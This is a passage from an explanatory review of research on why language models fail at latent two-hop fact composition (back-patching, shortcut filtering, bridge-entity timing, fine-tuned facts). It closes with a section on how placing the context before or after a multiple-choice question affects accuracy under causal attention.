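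Some failures may involve no usable bridge. Patchscopes found the bridge in 56% of the questions LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly and 41% of those it answered wrongly. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 73% and 61%. If the network never identified the bridge in the additional misses among wrong answers, those failures came from retrieval rather than timing.

The transfer columns suggest a different timing failure. In five models, information reached the final token earlier when the answer was wrong. In three of these, LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models, it began to move before the bridge was decodable, whereas in correct answers it moved afterwards. Information might be moving from "Imagine" to the final token before the "Imagine" position represents Lennon. But some or all of the difference could come from the attention test, which was looser for wrong answers and so would tend to detect a transfer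 sooner. For a correct answer, blocking attention had to destroy that answer, whereas for a wrong one any change in the generated text counted.

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues reasoned that if the bridge forms too high in the network, returning it to a lower layer should give the model another chance to use it. Their method, back-patching, works as follows:

1. Run the prompt and record the hidden state h(t, s) at token t and source layer s.
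2. Run the same prompt again, and at a lower target layer d replace h(t, d) with the recorded state.
3. Let the layers above d continue from there, and generate an answer by taking the most probable token at each step.
4. Repeat with other pairs of layers, and count the failure as repaired if any pair gives the correct answer.

The experimenter doesn't need to know the bridge entity, because the inserted state comes from the model's own run. Biran and colleagues applied the method separately at the last token of the first hop and at the final token of the prompt. These are the percentages of failures they repaired:

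| Model | Last token of the first hop | Final token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3 | 56.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 63.2 | 61.8 |

The often-quoted 66% repair rate comes from Pythia 6.9B, one of the two models in which the bridge appeared no later in failures than in successes. LLaMA 3 8B had the longest delay, and back-patching repaired 39% or 47% of its failures. If back-patching worked mainly by correcting lateness, we would expect it to repair the largest share of failures in the model with the longest delay.

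The layers that worked best also differed between the two positions. At the final token in LLaMA 2 13B, moving states from upper layers to lower ones worked best, which fits the idea that a late result gains access to facts in the lower layers. At the last token of the first hop, the best source layers were already low. Biran and colleagues suggest that repeating these layers gives the model a better chance of solving the first hop. This would help a model that had not yet identified Lennon, which is a different problem from identifying him too late to find his wife.

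### Why 66% is an upper bound

Back-patching allowed many attempts at each question. A network with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers in which the target lies below the source, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. A question counted as repaired if any pair succeeded, and the successful pair could differ between questions. Finding that pair requires knowing the correct answer. Using the method on new questions would require choosing the layers in advance, and a pair that corrects one answer may fail to correct another or may make a correct answer wrong.

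With so many attempts, a patch may produce the correct answer by accident. If each of 496 patches had a 0.1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, about 39% of failures would appear to be repaired. The true rate of accidental repairs may differ, because neighbouring pairs of layers often have similar effects and so real patches are not independent. The results therefore need to be compared with those from patches that should not help.

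*Hopping Too Late* reports no such comparison. Biran and colleagues also applied back-patching to questions that the models already answered correctly, with a success rate of 100%. But a question counted as a success if at least one pair of layers left its answer correct, so this result doesn't show how many correct answers a fixed pair would spoil. They did not insert random states or states from unrelated prompts. They acknowledge that back-patching in this form is not a practical way to answer questions, and expect chain of thought to work far better.

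*Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the usable gain from patching. The team fixed the source at layer 15 and the target at layer 8 in LLaMA 2 7B, and trained a classifier to decide which tokens to patch; it chose almost all of them. Accuracy on 1,024 two-hop questions rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% for chain of thought. The net gain was about 6% of the questions the model had got wrong, while patching with the best pair of layers for each question corrected 41% or 42% in the same model. These last two results are not fully comparable, because Jan and colleagues did not restrict their test to questions whose separate facts the model knew.

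In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) added a control that the original experiment lacked, though on a simpler task. SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 96% of questions that shift a weekday once and 36% of those that shift it twice, where guessing would give 14%. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers and compared each patch with a control patch that used a state from another prompt with a different answer. Moving a state from layer 16 to layer 13 gave 36.7% accuracy against 29.0% for the control, while moving one from layer 19 to layer 10 gave 33.3% against 31.9%. In a second run, on a larger set of questions, the second pair had the clear advantage over its control, with 40.0% against 31.2%. In a third run, the first pair again scored above its control, by 7.6 points on the original questions and 8.6 on new ones, and the second pair had no clear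 effect. Serval concludes that effects of this size do not reliably show where the second hop takes place. The patched scores also stayed close to the 36% that the model reached without patching, so part of the gap may exist because the control's mismatched state lowered accuracy.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) tested a related idea in models that take images as well as text. It back-patched the states of all the image tokens from a later layer to an earlier one, using one pair of layers for each model and task. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, but by only 0.3 to 2.4 points on factual recall. To check whether extra processing alone explained the gains, the study also back-patched text versions of the same tasks, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases.

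Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, asked why 11 of 14 vision-language models recalled fewer facts about a pictured object than a text model did when given the object's name. They argue that recognising the object is the first hop, and that it finishes too late. In three models with large losses, a probe could reliably identify the object only from the middle-to-late layers, while in two models with little or no loss, it could do so from early layers. Later recognition thus accompanied worse recall, a pattern the six text models did not consistently show, although the vision-language models also differed in how developers had trained them.

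Venhoff and colleagues then tested questions that the image model got wrong and its text counterpart got right. Inserting the text model's early MLP outputs into the image model recovered 35% of the answers, against 16% when they inserted them at random positions. Back-patching with fixed layers recovered 13%. The 35% is somewhat inflated, because they used the text model's answer to help choose the position. Even so, supplying the early layers' output worked much better than feeding a late state back into those layers.

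### How shortcuts imitate two-step reasoning

A correct answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence that the model used the intermediate answer. Articles about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so a model trained on them could connect the song to her directly, without first retrieving John Lennon. An observer who sees only the correct completion could mistake this for two lookups in sequence.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, distinguish this from a second kind of shortcut, in which the wording of the relation alone suggests a common answer. Both could affect their example, which asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The correct reasoning is that she was born in 1984 and the United States hosted that year. But she was also born in the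 United States, and that country is a frequent answer to questions about countries, so a model could answer correctly without retrieving the year.

Yang and colleagues built a test set, SOCRATES, from which they tried to remove both routes. They began with about 100,000 cases and discarded those in which the first entity and the answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232. These documents stand in for training data that most developers keep secret, so they cannot guarantee that a model never saw the two names together. For each model, they also removed correct answers that the model could still give when part of the question was missing, a method they took from Biran and colleagues. They also removed answers in which the model wrote out the intermediate step. They then measured how often a model answered the combined question correctly when it knew both single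 facts.

GPT-4o succeeded on 7.6% of these questions, and on 92.8% when it could reason in writing. Success depended strongly on the kind of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, GPT-4o succeeded on 84.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 82.6%. When it was a year, the rates were 5.7% and 6.7%. The overall figure is low largely because 6,975 of the 7,232 cases have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. These models date from 2024, but the average on any two-hop test depends on its mix of bridge types. Success was about three times as high in a version of the test with the same mix of relations but no protection against shortcuts.

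Genuine latent reasoning does seem to occur. Because OLMo 7B's training data is public, Yang and colleagues could check every sequence the model was trained on. In 110 cases, the model knew both single facts at some point in training. It answered the combined question in 13 of them, although the first entity and the answer had never appeared together. In 12 of those 13, it had learned the single facts first.

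Yang and colleagues say that Biran and colleagues overlooked shortcuts from the first entity to the answer. This is a little harsh, since Biran and colleagues filter with prompts like "The spouse of Imagine is", which test for exactly that association. But the prompt is odd, and a model that fails to complete it might still use the association when the full question mentions a performer. A document search catches cases that this filter would miss.

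Undetected shortcuts would affect *Hopping Too Late* in two ways. The comparison group could include questions that the model had answered without using the bridge, which would blur the difference between successes and failures. A back-patch could also strengthen a direct link between the song and Yoko Ono, so a repaired answer does not prove that the model completed the second hop from Lennon.

SOCRATES also gives a reason to doubt that lateness causes most failures. Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B and decoded the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The many failures on years may happen because the model does not form a usable bridge at any layer.

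### Testing the argument premise by premise

The timing argument requires four claims to be true of the same question. The early layers must store the link from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The model must identify Lennon only after those layers. The later layers must lack the link. And sending the state back must restore the answer because it lets the model use the link stored in the early layers.

The claim that early layers hold the link has reasonable support. The models answered the second question correctly on its own, and on the usual account, much of recall happens in the early and middle layers. But Biran and colleagues inferred the link's position from the general finding that early layers resolve the first hop, rather than locating the particular fact in each failed question.

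The comparison of successes and failures gave mixed evidence that the bridge arrives above those layers. Even in failures, Patchscopes first decoded it on average within the first 40% of the layers, which leaves many layers in which the network could continue the computation. The layer at which Patchscopes first decodes Lennon may also differ from the first layer at which the model can use that answer.

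Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested directly whether a correct intermediate answer can come too late. For questions such as who is the head of state of a person's country of citizenship, Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the country with the model's own representation of that country. This raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26% when done at layers 2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 22–34% when the question named the country. The same replacement failed at late layers. This is good causal evidence that the second hop needs the intermediate answer by a certain depth, but it does not show that the intermediate answers the model forms itself usually come too late.

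The least secure claim is that later layers lack the fact needed for the second hop. When the models answered correctly, the second hop appeared to take place in the mid-to-upper layers, so those layers can supply at least some facts. When the models failed, Patchscopes still decoded the correct answer from the final token in 33% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Patchscopes may have completed the lookup itself by running the state through further layers. If it didn't, the model had already reached Yoko Ono before it produced another name, and a fact missing from the later layers would not explain that.

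Back-patching restored the answer for a third to two thirds of the failures with at least one pair of layers, but this does not establish why it works. The second pass may let the model use the bridge to retrieve a fact stored in early layers, finish an incomplete first hop, strengthen a shortcut, or disrupt a wrong answer enough for the right one to replace it. The later layers might also hold the fact but be unable to retrieve it from the representation of Lennon they receive, a possibility that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines in models trained from scratch.

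## Why later layers fail to use an intermediate answer

A model may identify John Lennon by its middle layers and still not produce "Yoko Ono". The later layers may have no link from Lennon to Ono, or they may have the link but receive the representation of Lennon too late or in a form that does not activate it. The model might instead skip the sequence from song to Lennon to Ono, in which case there is no separate second step to repair. Researchers have tested these possibilities by controlling what a network learns, or by inserting the correct intermediate answer and checking whether the network uses it.

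### Facts that only the early layers learned

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes a network whose later layers lack facts that its earlier layers hold. The team trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts, each linking it to another entity, for a total of 40,000. The training data included every fact on its own and 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers, but the team left 2,000 of the facts (5%) out of the two-hop questions.

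The test questions were new combinations of facts. The team sorted them by whether each fact came from the 95% that the network had practised combining. The names of the four tests have one letter per hop, in order, with I for a practised fact and O for an unpractised one. The table gives accuracy in percent for the ordinary network and for a looped one described below.

| Test | First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
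|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | practised | practised | 100 | 100 |
| OI | unpractised | practised | over 80 | 97 |
| IO | practised | unpractised | near 0 | 97 |
| OO | unpractised | unpractised | near 0 | 84 |

Success depended almost entirely on whether the network had practised the second fact in two-hop form. If it had, it could usually combine that fact even with an unpractised first fact. Otherwise it failed, even though it answered correctly when asked about the second fact alone.

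The team attributes this to where each lookup takes place. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into a prediction. In a two-hop question, the lower layers look up the first fact and have the bridge entity ready at about layer 5, so the second lookup has to happen in the layers above. Training forces the upper layers to learn this lookup only for the facts practised in two-hop questions, not for the other 2,000.

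A linearity test checked whether the upper layers really do so little with single facts. The team took the hidden state at the relation token in some layer l and tried to predict the state of the same token in the top layer L with one matrix W:

h(L) ≈ W h(l)

They fitted the matrix W on some examples and measured its error on others. If the same matrix works for every fact, the layers in between are probably not looking up anything specific to an entity. The fit was nearly perfect from layer 5 on for single facts, but for two-hop questions it was much worse at layer 5 and improved gradually in the layers above, where the model was doing the second lookup.

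A good linear fit is indirect evidence, so the team also blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. On single-fact questions, blocking the relation token's attention to the entity barely affected accuracy in layers 6 to 8 but cut it sharply in lower layers. On two-hop questions, by contrast, blocking the path from the bridge entity had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8.

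If the upper layers lack these 2,000 lookups, training them on the lookups should repair the failures. The team fed pairs of hidden states, one for an entity and one for a relation, into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output the correct answer for each unpractised fact. Accuracy on the IO and OO tests rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions about those facts.

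The looped network doesn't need that extra stage. It has only four distinct layers and runs through them twice, feeding the output of the first pass into the second. Once it has computed the bridge entity, it can therefore reuse a lookup that the lower layers learned from a single fact. Accuracy rose to 97% on IO questions and 84% on OO questions, though an appendix lists lower scores for the looped network, about 60% on OO and 80% on OI. On sentences built from real Wikidata facts, looped networks reached 74% to 79% on IO and 62% to 66% on OO.

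The loop also changes how the network represents the bridge. In the ordinary network, the bridge's hidden state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the state the same entity has at layer 1 when the prompt names it. In the looped network, the similarity was 0.81, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Copying a state from layer 5 into a lower layer of the ordinary network might therefore fail, because the lower layers have never received an entity in that form.

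For this small network, the timing explanation holds. The lookup exists below layer 5, but the bridge entity is not available until layer 5 or later, so the network cannot use them together. It is less clear how far this applies to large models. The 2,000 invented facts came in one fixed format, while ordinary training text mentions Yoko Ono in many sentences that refer to Lennon indirectly, such as "the singer and his wife". Such sentences could train the later layers to do the lookup, which the invented facts did not.

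### How late the bridge may arrive

It is hard to know which layers of a pretrained model hold which lookups, but Shi inserted the correct entity at one layer at a time to show how late it can arrive and still be useful. In Llama-3-8B, insertion worked best up to layer 10, and the benefit faded in the layers above. The results for the two Qwen models were similar.

Shi then measured the layer at which later tokens stop using the bridge. While the model answered two-hop questions from its own knowledge, Shi blocked all later tokens from attending to the bridge position from a chosen layer upward. Shi defined the end of reading as the lowest starting layer at which the model kept at least 90% of its correct answers. This was layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and 26 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. Shi calls the range of layers in which later tokens use the bridge the reading window. An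 entity that appears partway through this window can already be too late, even though later tokens continue to attend to its position for many more layers.

Biran and colleagues found that LLaMA 3 8B, unaided, forms the bridge at layer 8.9 on average when it answers correctly and at layer 11.9 when it answers wrongly. These averages fall on either side of the layer 10 limit, as the timing explanation predicts. But the two studies used different questions and methods, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

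The window also does not explain some of the successes in the attention experiment. Blocking access to the bridge position from the early layers onward removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers, so the model produced the rest without any later token reading the bridge at that position. Some of these answers probably came from shortcuts of the kind that Yang and colleagues tried to exclude from their test set.

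### Facts stored as words to say

Shi mainly studies facts added to a finished model by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small amount of text. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B learned the false fact that gelato was created in Portugal. Asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, it still answered "Rome". In another, it learned that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. Asked for the official language of her country of citizenship, it answered "Latvia".

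Shi tested 213 such questions on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the models could state the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions. With the original facts, learned in pretraining, they answered 51% to 54% of the same questions. Researchers call this failure to combine newly learned facts the "two-hop curse."

One possible cause is that the new country appears at the bridge position too late. To test this, Shi compared the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the country with two reference states, which the original model produced when it read the name of the old or the new country in a neutral sentence ("This is about Portugal"). At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, where later tokens stop reading from this position, the state was closer to the new country in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards.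 So for most questions, the new country had still not replaced the old one by that layer.

To test whether this caused the errors, Shi left the fine-tuned model unchanged and replaced one hidden state at the bridge position, in a layer inside the reading window, with the reference state for the new country. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. It reached 35–45% in Llama-3-8B and 45–51% in Qwen3-8B. When Shi instead inserted the state for the old country or an unrelated entity as a control, accuracy was at most 20%.

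This control makes the result much more convincing than a repair by back-patching. The gain cannot come from extra processing or from disturbing a wrong answer, because a wrong entity disturbs the network just as much. Shi also did not search hundreds of layer pairs for one that happened to work. The later layers produced the right answer once they received the right entity, so they evidently held the second fact and could retrieve it.

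The fault therefore lies in how fine-tuning stored the first fact. Training rewarded the model for producing "Portugal" after a sentence about gelato's origin, and the model learned to do that without learning to represent "the country where gelato originated" as Portugal while processing a longer question. Running the layers again or starting the lookup sooner would not help much if the model still represents that phrase as Italy. Shi does at one point describe the fine-tuned bridge as late, and the model does produce "Portugal" at the very end of the network when asked directly.

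Shi's remedy changes the training. It adds a penalty that is small when the model's state for the phrase resembles the reference state for the new entity:

penalty = ‖h(phrase) − h(entity)‖² / ‖h(entity)‖²

Both states come from the layer where reading ends. A second penalty keeps the same relation unchanged for a few other subjects. With this training, the models answered 62% to 71% of the 213 questions, more than they did with their original knowledge. When Shi instead pulled the phrase's state toward the vector that makes the model output the entity's name, accuracy was only 22% or 23%. A state that makes the model output "Portugal" is evidently different from one the second lookup can use.

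The same problem may affect facts learned in pretraining. Shi trained Qwen2.5-7B again, with the penalty, on facts it already knew. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89% on two-hop questions whose second facts were not part of this training, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. The model could state both facts separately for every question in the test, so at least some ordinary two-hop failures seem to come from the form of the first fact. This result comes from one model and about 200 questions.

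### Answers that appear before the bridge

All of this assumes that a model finds Lennon first and Ono afterwards. Liu and colleagues question that assumption because the final answer can sometimes be decoded at a lower layer than the first bridge entity, which they call layer-order inversion. In Llama 3 8B, the averages showed inversion only for four-hop questions, but it also occurred in many individual questions with fewer hops. Among questions where they could decode both entities, the answer appeared at the lower layer in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

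One explanation is that a model recalls facts at the end of the prompt as well as at the subject, where recall is usually thought to happen. When a question asks for the official language of someone's country, recall at the end of the prompt may make a few common languages more likely before the model has worked out who the person is. The upper layers then select from the answers recalled so far. If this is right, a model fails a two-hop question because it recalled the answer too weakly or because the upper layers did not select it.

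Liu and colleagues suggest that a state from a deep layer already favours the right answer, and that back-patching it into an earlier layer strengthens this preference rather than making a late bridge entity available sooner. This is their interpretation, and they did not test it with a new patching experiment. It would explain why back-patching sometimes worked in models where the bridge entity was not late.

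The measurements behind layer-order inversion are noisy, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. When Patchscopes decodes a state from a shallow layer, it may generate more or less random text that happens to mention a common country or city. The analysis records the first layer at which an entity appears, so a single accidental match can make an answer seem to emerge earlier than it does. Liu and colleagues adopted Biran and colleagues' procedure, which produces 96 texts per source layer in a 32-layer model. If one text in a thousand contained the answer by chance, independently of the others, 38% of questions would have a false match within the first five layers.

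Liu and colleagues tried to remove such matches by keeping only the 10% of decoded texts most similar to the question. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer still came first on average, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 under one version of the filter and 0.8 under another. In GPT-J, the other model they tested, the final answer never came before the first bridge entity on average, even for four-hop questions. The inversion is therefore less general than one might conclude from the 70% figure.

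They also tested whether early signs of the answer affect the output. For each layer and token, they replaced the hidden state with one from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject, and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, changing the early-layer states of the last few tokens had a larger effect than changing those of the subject, but in Llama 3 8B it had a much smaller effect. Early recall at the end of the prompt seems to matter more in GPT-J, the weaker model.

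Networks can learn to retrieve the steps in order. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts and on questions with two to four hops. To see where a four-hop network used each intermediate answer, they inserted states from a second question that differed only in that answer. Changing the first entity mattered most in layer 1, changing the second mattered in layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones mattered in progressively higher layers. This is better evidence of order than decoding alone, because it measures which information affects the output.

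This required a lot of training. In the larger of the two invented worlds, with 500 entities and 20 relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for two hops. Three hops took about 10 times as many, and four hops about 100 times. Teaching the shorter questions first reduced the four-hop requirement to five times the two-hop amount. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain such dense practice at four-hop questions, so a pretrained model may well fall back on looser associations for them, which would reconcile the two studies.

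Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers L must grow with the number of hops k for some sets of relations:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per value, d is the width of the hidden states and H is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on which entity the question names. The bound is of little use for questions of realistic length because, with 16-bit values and the width and number of heads of the smallest GPT-2, it stays below one layer until k exceeds a million. The evidence that each hop takes its own layers comes from the patching experiment.

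Shi's results suggest that models answer two-hop questions one hop after the other. With the wrong bridge entity, accuracy was at most 20%. In models that Shi had trained with the penalty, putting the old entity back lowered accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. The bridge entity should have mattered little if the models had recalled the answer directly from the wording.

### What training prepares a model to combine

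The failures so far depend heavily on how a model learned its facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024) studied this with fictional facts, which rule out shortcuts from pretraining. They invented 693 chains of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth, and fine-tuned four models on the individual facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born. On the other 243, the models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, but usually succeeded when they could write the spouse's name first.

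Balesni and colleagues tested the timing explanation. If facts landed in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in a usable order, so a model limited only by layer order should answer about half of the questions. They also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed close to chance.

This result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the timing explanation, in which the second fact only needs to be stored in a higher layer than the first. The experiment was imperfect because training in stages also weakened the models' recall of single facts, and the last stage of each round updated all the layers. Still, the outcome agrees with the other findings. A fact in layer 20 doesn't help if the network can retrieve it only from the name "Lennon" and not from the state the lower layers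 produce. Balesni and colleagues similarly suggest that the model learns the spouse's name as an output but later needs it as an input.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on first facts, which linked fictional people to real things, and left the second fact to the model's existing knowledge. For example, one first fact was that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala. The model then correctly answered about 20% of questions that needed both facts, such as the year her favourite language came out, although it answered about 65% correctly when asked about the second facts alone. Shi repeated this experiment and got 17%, but the model already got 8% right before this fine-tuning, so some of the successes are lucky guesses. Shi's penalty raised the score from 17% to 49%.

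Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can combine two separately learned facts if one comes from pretraining, but their experiment supports this only when the pretrained fact is the second one. Similarly, the eight-layer network succeeded when it had practice with the second fact and failed when it had practice with the first instead. Shi does report scores of 81% to 89% on questions in which only the last fact was new, but this is weak evidence that the model combined facts, because the answer was the word it had just practised producing.

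A looped network still needs the right training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, created two separate groups of 500 entities and trained networks on all the single facts about both groups, but on two-hop sentences about only the first. An ordinary eight-layer transformer and a plain looped one each answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions about the second group correctly.

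Two differences may explain why looping worked so much better in the earlier experiment. The network there was trained on about seven two-hop questions per practised fact, compared with two here, though doubling the number to four here did not help. Nearly every entity had also appeared as a bridge in some other training question, whereas the entities in Zhang and Chen's second group never had.

Zhang and Chen got the loop to work by converting the network's first-pass prediction of the bridge entity back into the vector that normally represents that entity as an input token. If the prediction is uncertain, the network averages the input vectors, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that token. When training scored only the final answer, two versions of this design answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly at their best.

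When Zhang and Chen gave the second pass the raw hidden state instead, accuracy was at most 3%, even though the network had identified the correct bridge entity in at least 99.9% of cases. The second pass had access to every fact and received the right entity before it began, so the form of the entity can explain this failure, but lateness cannot.

Real language models learn to predict every word in a sentence, and under this training the gains did not last. The best version reached an average accuracy of 78%, then fell to 49% by the end of training. The networks could still recall every fact about the second group and usually still found the right bridge. Inserting the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 points. The failure was in the second hop, and Zhang and Chen do not know the cause. In one variant of the training, the decline disappeared when they scored only the answer in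 two-hop sentences.

Models also fail to combine facts that are all given in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models three people's birth years, then three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann," and asked for Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The models were base models, which have had no training as assistants, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and at least a trillion tokens of training text. Nearly all of them scored within five percentage points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

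The same models could repeat a birth year stated directly in a short prompt at least 99% of the time, so missing or badly stored facts cannot explain their errors. Ann's birth year had already appeared when the prompt linked her to Bob, so the network could have attached the year to Bob while processing that statement, but these models had apparently not yet learned to do so. Balesni and colleagues got some correct answers when they gave Llama 3 8B both facts in the prompt, but that model had received far more training. The models in both studies are small by the standards of late 2026, so neither result sets a limit for current systems.

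### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts different failures and a different fix. The table applies each explanation to the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

| If the cause is | These questions should fail together | This should repair them |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers never learned the lookup | All that end in Lennon's spouse, whatever leads to Lennon | Training only the later layers to get from Lennon to Ono |
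| Lennon appears too late | Those whose first fact takes many layers to retrieve | Moving the model's own state for Lennon to a lower layer |
| The first fact is stored in the wrong form | All that start from the performer of "Imagine", whatever they ask about him | Inserting the state for the name "Lennon", but not moving the model's own state |
| Recall of the answer is too weak | Those whose wording gives few hints of Ono | Anything that makes "Ono" more likely, even with another performer in Lennon's place |
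| The model has not learned to combine facts | Two-hop questions in general, even with both facts in the prompt | Practice on two-hop questions about other people |

The first two causes are the easiest to confuse, because in both cases the network might succeed if it received Lennon at a lower layer. A second question can distinguish them if it passes through Lennon at the same layer as the first, such as a question about his place of birth. If the model answers that correctly, Lennon did not arrive too late for the later layers to use, and they probably lack the specific link to Ono.

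A researcher can test whether the model uses the intermediate answer, Lennon, by replacing the hidden state that represents him with one that represents Paul McCartney. A model that uses the intermediate answer should then output the name of someone McCartney married, while one that maps the wording directly to the final answer should still output "Yoko Ono".

Several causes may contribute to failures in the same model, and these studies did not run all the tests on the same failures. Looking for the patterns in the middle column would be an easy way to start, since it requires only the model's answers. Researchers could ask many questions that share a first or a second fact and see which ones fail together.

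## Prompt order and evidence that arrives after it is needed

In two-hop questions, information may appear in too late a layer to be useful. Information can also appear too late in the prompt. Because of the causal mask, a clue at the end of a prompt cannot change how the model represents the words at the beginning. Multiple-choice questions about a passage are a good way to study this because a tester can move the passage from the start of the prompt to the end without changing its wording.

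### One question in two orders

Suppose the passage is "The museum closes on Mondays, so Lena took her brother to the zoo." The question asks where Lena took her brother, and the options are (A) the museum, (B) the zoo, (C) the library and (D) the park. One prompt gives the context (the passage), then the question, then the options, while the other gives the question, then the options, then the context. Both end by asking for a letter. The table shows which parts of the prompt the tokens in each part can use information from. Within a part, each token can use only itself and the tokens before it.

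| Tokens in | Context first | Context last |
|---|---|---|
| Context | context | question, options, context |
| Question | context, question | question |
| Options | context, question, options | question, options |
| Final request for a letter | everything | everything |

The hidden states at "zoo" in option B can encode a match with the sentence about Lena's trip only if the context comes first. If it comes last, they are the same whether Lena goes to the zoo or to the library.

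Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, put this formally. Write C, Q and O for the context, question and options, and h(O) for the hidden states of the options. Then

context first: h(O) = f(C, Q, O)

context last: h(O) = f(Q, O), and therefore I(h(O); C | Q, O) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity carries about another. Once the question and options are fixed, the options' hidden states in the second prompt order carry no information about the context.

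The mask also restricts the context-first order, because the passage's hidden states depend on the passage alone and cannot reflect the question. With the context last, the hidden states at "zoo" in the passage can draw on both the question and option B. Each order therefore allows comparison in only one direction. Which order works better cannot be predicted from the mask alone, because it depends on where models have learned to compare options with evidence.

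### How much the order matters

Ok and Lee tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions with passages: LogiQA (logic problems), SciQ (science), and RACE-M and RACE-H (English exams for middle and high schools). For each question, they took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer.

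Average accuracy was 69.26% with the context first and 54.54% with the context last, a gap of 14.72 percentage points. Each of the 21 models had lower average accuracy with the context last. The gap was about 6 points on LogiQA, 7 on SciQ, 25 on RACE-M and 21 on RACE-H.

Ok and Lee conclude that longer passages widen the gap, since the RACE passages are several times as long as the others. But the small gaps on LogiQA and SciQ have other explanations. LogiQA is so hard for these models that they averaged only 39% even with the context first, and models can answer many SciQ questions without the passage. Length also doesn't explain why RACE-M has a larger gap than RACE-H, since its passages are shorter.

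### Three explanations and their tests

One possible explanation is that models have seen few prompts with the context last. Ok and Lee reasoned that instruction tuning would widen the gap between the two orders, because instruction data usually puts the context first. But the gap was nearly the same in nine base models and their instruction-tuned versions, 14.70 points against 14.12. Ok and Lee also gave the models up to five worked examples in the context-last order, but five examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, to 57.6%.

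These tests do not entirely rule out unfamiliarity. Base models learn from ordinary text, where a passage probably comes before questions about it more often than after them, so both versions of a model may share a bias toward that order. The worked examples also helped some models much more than others, adding 11 points for Qwen3-0.6B and almost 9 for Gemma 2 2B. A better test would train a model on equal numbers of prompts in both orders.

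A model might also forget the options while it processes a long passage. Ok and Lee asked the models to repeat each option word for word after the whole prompt. The models succeeded 93.5% of the time when the context came first and 94.7% when it came last, so forgetting is an unlikely cause.

The third explanation is the causal mask. If the mask causes the gap, the gap should disappear in models whose tokens can also draw on later tokens. Ok and Lee tested six such models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families and found almost no gap. However, the models scored between 21% and 24%, while guessing would score 25%. Because they could not do the task in either order, their results cannot show whether order has an effect.

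Flan-T5 is a more useful comparison because it can do the task and its encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions. Its four versions had an average gap of 2.3 points, and the largest scored 77.4% with the context first and 76.0% with it last. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked words, scored 77.6% with the context first and 78.0% with it last. FalconMamba-7B, which has no attention but processes text from left to right, fell from 72.2% to 54.0% when the context came last. This suggests that the gap comes from left-to-right processing in general, of which the causal mask is one form.

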